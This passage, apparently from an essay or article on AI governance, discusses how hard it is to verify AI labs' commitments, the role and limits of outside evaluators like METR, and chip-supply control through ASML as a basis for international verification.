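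The 14-day rule is even harder to check because it exempts research on safety, and the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. An auditor with access to computer records could confirm when a training run started, but would have to judge what the researchers were trying to achieve.

Outside evaluators are the best answer so far. Amodei compares them to supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and METR's report on Anthropic's speed shows that they can tell the public things it wouldn't otherwise know. But Zvi Mowshowitz observes that companies haven't given them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators also lack the legal authority of bank supervisors, so an AI company can currently withdraw its invitation.

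Verification between countries would have to rely on something scarce that every competitor needs, as American physicists needed journals in 1940. The nearest equivalent in AI is ASML, a Dutch company with a near-monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips. People in the industry told Nielsen that its technology was surprisingly hard to copy, and he thinks a rival might need well over a decade to do so. Whoever controls those machines can limit how many chips a country gets without inspecting its data centres. But the United States has used this power to hold China back while American companies continue to build, so China has little reason to see such limits as part of a shared agreement.
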